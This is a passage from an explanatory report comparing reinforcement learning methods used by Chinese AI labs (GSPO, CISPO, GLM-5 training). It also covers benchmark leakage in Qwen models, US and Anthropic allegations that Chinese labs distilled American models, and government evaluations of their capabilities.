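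On that Qwen3 model, GSPO performed better than GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though GRPO used the replayed routes and the team had carefully tuned GRPO's clipping. GSPO also trained the model faster despite dropping about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba then used GSPO for later Qwen3 models.

GSPO's benefit is better established than the Qwen team's explanation for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a preliminary test on a Qwen3 model of the same size. One version kept GSPO's clipping rule, which drops whole answers, but did not weight the remaining answers by *s*ᵢ. Its learning curve mostly overlapped with that of the version with the weights. The benefit may therefore come from the clipping rule rather than the corrected weights that the Qwen team's theory emphasizes.

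Later research has used GSPO as a standard tool. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it at every stage of training agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it to train models for scientific peer review, citing its stability with mixture-of-experts models. *HISPO* (2026) instead proposes an alternative, because GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and cannot distinguish its parts.

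### Meta's comparison

The best evidence on the three methods comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2026. The work was done mostly at Meta, with several universities, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out which methods keep improving as labs use more computation.

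The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and set 1,000 problems aside for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. They then fitted a curve to the share of correct answers:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the computation spent so far, *R*₀ the starting score and *A* the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*-mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a high *B* can score highest early on but later be overtaken by one with a higher *A*. Three repeat runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in *A*.

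GSPO and CISPO both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss, the formula that training optimizes. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. It was also easier to tune, since caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. A token with a ratio of 3 would keep its full weight under any of these caps. Changing DAPO's upper clip changed its ceiling. GSPO tolerated small changes to its limits, but the Qwen team's published values worked poorly, and the researchers had to use limits about ten times as wide.

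GSPO training also broke down several times partway through. Restarting from a saved copy worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama 4 Scout, Meta's larger mixture-of-experts model. The Scout failure counts against GSPO, because its main claimed advantage was stable training of such models. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their own code and found none, but could not rule one out.

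MiniMax's FP32 fix raised the ceiling substantially, from 0.52 to 0.61, and Meta's researchers credited MiniMax with it. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models with standard attention, but the fix helped Meta's test model, which was small and did not use a mixture of experts. The fix was therefore more widely useful than MiniMax had reported.

The researchers combined CISPO, the FP32 fix and other choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to its results from the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and the results from the second half closely followed that curve. ScaleRL also reached a higher performance ceiling than the complete recipes of DeepSeek, DAPO, MiniMax and the French company Mistral.

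The comparison of losses was limited to mathematics problems, although a later ScaleRL run included programming. It also tested DAPO's loss without dynamic sampling, the technique that produced the largest single gain in ByteDance's experiments. ScaleRL does use a related technique, which the researchers trace to another ByteDance model. It leaves out questions whose answers all earn the same reward.

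CISPO's advantage also shrank in the finished recipe. When the researchers replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss, the ceiling stayed about the same and training became somewhat less efficient. Removing the FP32 fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped Scout. Both MiniMax contributions may therefore matter most when the rest of the training setup is less stable.

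The ceilings are extrapolations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually flattens only late in training, after more computation than most projects can use, and that several later studies instead fit a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of computation. In the paper's own tests, both kinds of curve fitted well and predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the computation used for fitting. Meta tested its predictions over a similar range.

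Khatri and colleagues describe CISPO as simply a combination of the basic policy gradient and truncated importance sampling, which they trace to a 2008 statistics paper. Their study therefore doesn't show that CISPO was a radical invention. ScaleRL also relies on PipelineRL, from the American company ServiceNow, which reduces idle time by sending each model update to the answer-generating chips immediately. MiniMax's achievement was to identify a damaging side effect of the usual clip and find a simple remedy. Meta, a competitor with its own models, data and code, then chose that remedy over the alternatives.

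### Zhipu's specialist models and training software

Zhipu based the reinforcement learning for GLM-4.5 on GRPO. Its main change was to start by training separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. According to *GLM-4.5*, the team trained each expert on a small set of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning in that expert's field. It distilled the experts into one model by generating millions of sample answers with them, filtering out wrong, repetitive and badly formatted ones, and training the base model on the rest. Some samples included long reasoning and others did not, so the combined model could either reason at length or reply directly.

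Zhipu did not publish a comparison between this procedure and training one model on all the fields together, so the procedure's benefit is unproven. The team tested several more minor choices on a smaller model. In one test, it switched late in training to problems that the model failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. The model's scores kept rising, while a model that stayed with moderately difficult problems stopped improving.

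In another test, training with a limit of 64,000 tokens from the start worked better than raising the limit in stages. MiniMax had raised M1's limit in stages, from 40,000 tokens to 80,000. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Zhipu's model had already learned to write 64,000-token answers, and a shorter limit made it lose that ability.

Zhipu also released slime, the software it used for this training. Slime uses a shared data store to connect two existing tools, Megatron for updating the model and SGLang for generating answers. For mathematics and programming problems, the same chips can alternate between generating and training. For agent tasks, which can take a long and unpredictable time, separate groups of chips generate and train at the same time. Slime is more a useful piece of engineering than a new learning method, and Zhipu kept using it for its next major model.

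Outside researchers have adopted at least one technique that Zhipu used. When a model reasons for too long, ScaleRL inserts an instruction to stop and give a final answer. Khatri and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-4.1V and Alibaba's Qwen3 as earlier examples of this technique.

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes what Zhipu added in February 2026. In agent training, the model may be updated several times while it works on one task, so a single attempt can contain tokens from different versions. Storing every version to calculate exact probability ratios would be impractical, so Zhipu records each token's probability when the model generates it and uses that as the old probability in the ratio. It ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, and discards attempts that began too many versions ago. The team acknowledges that its rule for ignoring tokens resembles an existing technique,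 IcePop, but describes its own as simpler and more stable. It gives no measurements to support this.

GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use, which can make it lose earlier skills. In a last stage, saved copies from earlier stages act as teachers. The model writes its own answers, and the advantage of each token becomes

$$\hat{A}_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}$$

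If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the current model does, the token has a positive advantage, so training makes that token more likely. Zhipu took the basic algorithm from earlier work and used it to recover lost skills.

For reasoning, GLM-5 still uses GRPO, with the same clip limits as DAPO (0.8 and 1.28), so neither GSPO nor CISPO had become universal among Chinese labs. Zhipu also had a problem similar to the one MiniMax had fixed with FP32. Some fast software for GLM-5's sparse attention could select different tokens from the same input. Training deteriorated within a few steps until the team switched to a slower method that always selects the same ones.

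Zhipu also changed the Muon optimizer for GLM-5's pre-training, splitting the large attention matrices by head and orthogonalizing each part separately. The attention logits then stayed stable without clipping, which makes the method another alternative to Moonshot's QK-Clip. Moonshot's later Per-Head Muon appears to use a similar idea.

For GLM-5's training in mathematics and science, Zhipu looked for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models" such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. GLM-5's training therefore depended partly on American systems, though this does not mean that it trained on their answers.

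## What benchmark scores, Western reviewers and copying allegations show

A high benchmark score shows that a model is capable, but not where the capability came from. The developer may have found a better training method, used more computation, trained on the test questions by accident, or copied answers from a stronger model. Most public ratings of Chinese models compare finished products, so they cannot separate these causes.

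### Ratings in 2024 and 2025

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and reported that the 72-billion-parameter version was competitive with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Qwen3 followed in April 2025. That summer, Interconnects ranked Chinese open-model developers in tiers, with Qwen and DeepSeek in the first, Moonshot and Zhipu in the second, MiniMax in the third and ByteDance Seed in the fourth. Because the ranking covered only open releases, ByteDance's low place is weak evidence about the quality of its research.

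Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the top open model and fifth overall on LMArena on 17 July 2025, based on about 3,000 votes, according to *Kimi K2*. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. With so few votes, chance alone could shift a model's share of wins by almost two percentage points either way. Voters also choose the answer they prefer, which isn't always the correct one.

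In Moonshot's own tests, K2 performed close to the best American models in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software, K2 scored 65.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 54.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 34.4. K2 beat Opus 4 by 53.7 to 47.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. But Moonshot compared the models without extended reasoning, so the results do not show how K2 compared with American models at their strongest.

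The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
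| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |

CAISI scored Opus 4 almost six points lower on SWE-bench Verified than Moonshot did, so the two sources' scores are not directly comparable. CAISI measured what the model could do and did not say whether Moonshot's methods were original.

OpenAI's comments on Zhipu are even less useful as evidence of original research. *Chinese Progress at the Front*, an OpenAI newsletter that Axios covered on 25 June in *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025), credits Zhipu with "notable progress" in winning government customers abroad. It also describes Zhipu as "independently developing rival models", in a sentence about its competition with DeepSeek, but does not discuss any of Zhipu's methods. The NeurIPS award for Alibaba's gated attention is better evidence of originality, because the committee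 judged a method and the experiments behind it.

### Leaked test questions

Some of Qwen's mathematics scores partly reflected memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent, without having seen the endings. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

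Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random, while Llama gained little or nothing. The team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, was trying to explain why. Qwen might have been good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or the training might have helped it recall answers it had already seen.

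To find out, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This supports the memory explanation, though long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from the problems in MATH-500. Shao and colleagues, who had reported the effect of random rewards, had proposed instead that the training helped by making Qwen reason in computer code more often, which it already did frequently. A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), also attributes the effect to memorization.

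The leak weakens some of the evidence for the reinforcement learning methods from ByteDance and MiniMax, because both labs measured their progress with Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions when given the first 60 percent of each question's text, and the mathematics version could complete 6. Neither completed any from AIME 2025. The study did not test the 32B model, but if that model had also memorized some questions, a training method could have raised its score partly by improving recall. The Meta-led comparison is therefore more important, because it used a different model.

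Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen's training text came from the public web, including GitHub pages that contain benchmark problems and their solutions. A leak of benchmark questions into that text therefore does not prove that Alibaba cheated. It also isn't evidence of distillation, since the model could have memorized the questions without using a rival's answers.

### The distillation allegations

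In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Both labs' requests focused on programming and tool use, and Moonshot's also covered data analysis and computer vision. Anthropic's post did not name Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu or ByteDance.

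Anthropic said information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked the other campaign to MiniMax through similar information and technical traces, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also said other companies had corroborated some of its findings.

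Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. It competes with the accused labs and used the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But it is also best placed to see who uses Claude. None of the three labs had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the allegations.

In June, Anthropic made a further accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters obtained. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

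Two more detailed accounts appeared in September: a joint advisory by the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese companies' use of distillation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

| Lab | Distillation in 2025, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | Exchanges with Claude in 2026, according to Anthropic |
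|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | GPT-4o data used to train Kimi K2 | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini outputs used to improve M2, late 2025 | No count given |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 outputs, late 2025; no model named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days, June and July |
| ByteDance | None | None |

Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 are the only 2025 models from these five labs named in the allegations. In its February post, Anthropic did not date the two labs' campaigns or name the models they were meant to improve. The allegation against Alibaba concerns late 2025, after it had released Qwen3 and published GSPO. MiniMax had also published its work on lightning attention and CISPO by mid-2025.

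The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period. The list for MiniMax-M2 includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a month after M2, so MiniMax could have used it only for a later version. These discrepancies don't refute the main allegation, but they show that a model's presence on a list doesn't prove that it helped train a particular release.

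The evidence about Kimi K3 is similarly uncertain. The agencies agree with Kratsios that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's activity mentions only Opus models.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. That defence does not address whether the labs broke the American companies' terms. Alibaba had not responded to questions about Anthropic's June letter when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert quoted in that article, Tian Feng, used to head a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese company that Anthropic accused in September.

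### What distillation can explain

Distillation could explain much of a model's skill as an agent. A model trained on Claude's answers can learn to imitate how Claude chooses tools, decides what to do next and recovers from mistakes. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved such skills with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. That result makes the effect plausible but doesn't measure how much any Chinese model gained.

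Training on a rival's answers to programming tasks cannot supply a new optimizer or attention design, such as Moonshot's MuonClip or MiniMax's lightning attention. A lab could still ask Claude for help with its research, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude in 2026 to advance its work on model architecture. If true, this could reduce the credit Alibaba deserves for its newest designs. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have made that allegation about GSPO or gated attention, which Alibaba published in 2025.

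The amounts of data also suggest that distillation mattered mainly in post-training. The agencies estimate that six Chinese companies together extracted billions of tokens. Kimi K2 alone used 15.5 trillion tokens in pre-training, so even 15 billion copied tokens would be about 0.1 percent of that. Post-training uses far less text, so the same number of tokens could have a much larger effect there.

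Kimi K2's tool use is the hardest case to judge, because Moonshot presents its method for making the training data as one of the model's main contributions. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated more than 20,000 artificial ones. It created thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and gave each one tasks with written standards for success. Language models simulated the users, and a simulator returned the results of each tool call, including some failures. The team used a judge model to keep only the attempts that met the standards. For programming tasks, it also ran the code in real software environments.

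*Kimi K2* states that Moonshot's earlier K1.5 model and other in-house models wrote candidate answers for post-training. It does not name the models that simulated users or judged the attempts. If one of these was American, it would have influenced the training data even though Moonshot's own models wrote the answers. The agencies allege that GPT-4o data went into K2 but do not specify what kind or how much, so their account and Moonshot's could both be true.

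Moonshot reports that the artificial tool-use data significantly improved K2, but gives no comparison with a version trained without it. It did test another of its data methods, which uses a language model to rewrite factual texts in different styles. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, an early version of K2 answered 23.8 percent of questions correctly after training on the original texts ten times, and 28.9 percent after training once on each of ten rewritten versions. This is good evidence that rewriting helps. But Moonshot does not name the model that did the rewriting, so readers can't tell from this result how much of the gain depended on that model's quality.

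Reinforcement learning is another possible source of K2's 65.8 percent programming score. Moonshot collected many software problems from GitHub, along with tests that could check a solution automatically, and trained K2 on them. K2 could therefore improve without a rival's answers. The published evidence does not show how much of the score came from this training and how much, if any, came from distillation.

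In the September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. If so, some people who thought they were testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service were testing Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

### Standing in 2026 and American use

Chinese models have since risen in the rankings. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. In July, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third.

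A Chinese model can rank highly and still be considerably behind the best American models. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3 was also well behind in cybersecurity when the British and American governments tested it in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But K3 did not reach the most serious level, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

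By September, the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a restricted American model from five months earlier. The committee, which investigated jointly with the House select committee on China, concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in this field. But Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu distilled another American lab's top model specifically for its cybersecurity skills. Much of the new capability may therefore come from an American model.

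The American company Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The House committees also examined Airbnb and DoorDash. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and found that low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to adopt Chinese models. A company choosing a model for these reasons has little need to know where its abilities came from. Arcee's use of Alibaba's gate and Meta's use of CISPO are better evidence of original research, because those companies used the methods in their own models.
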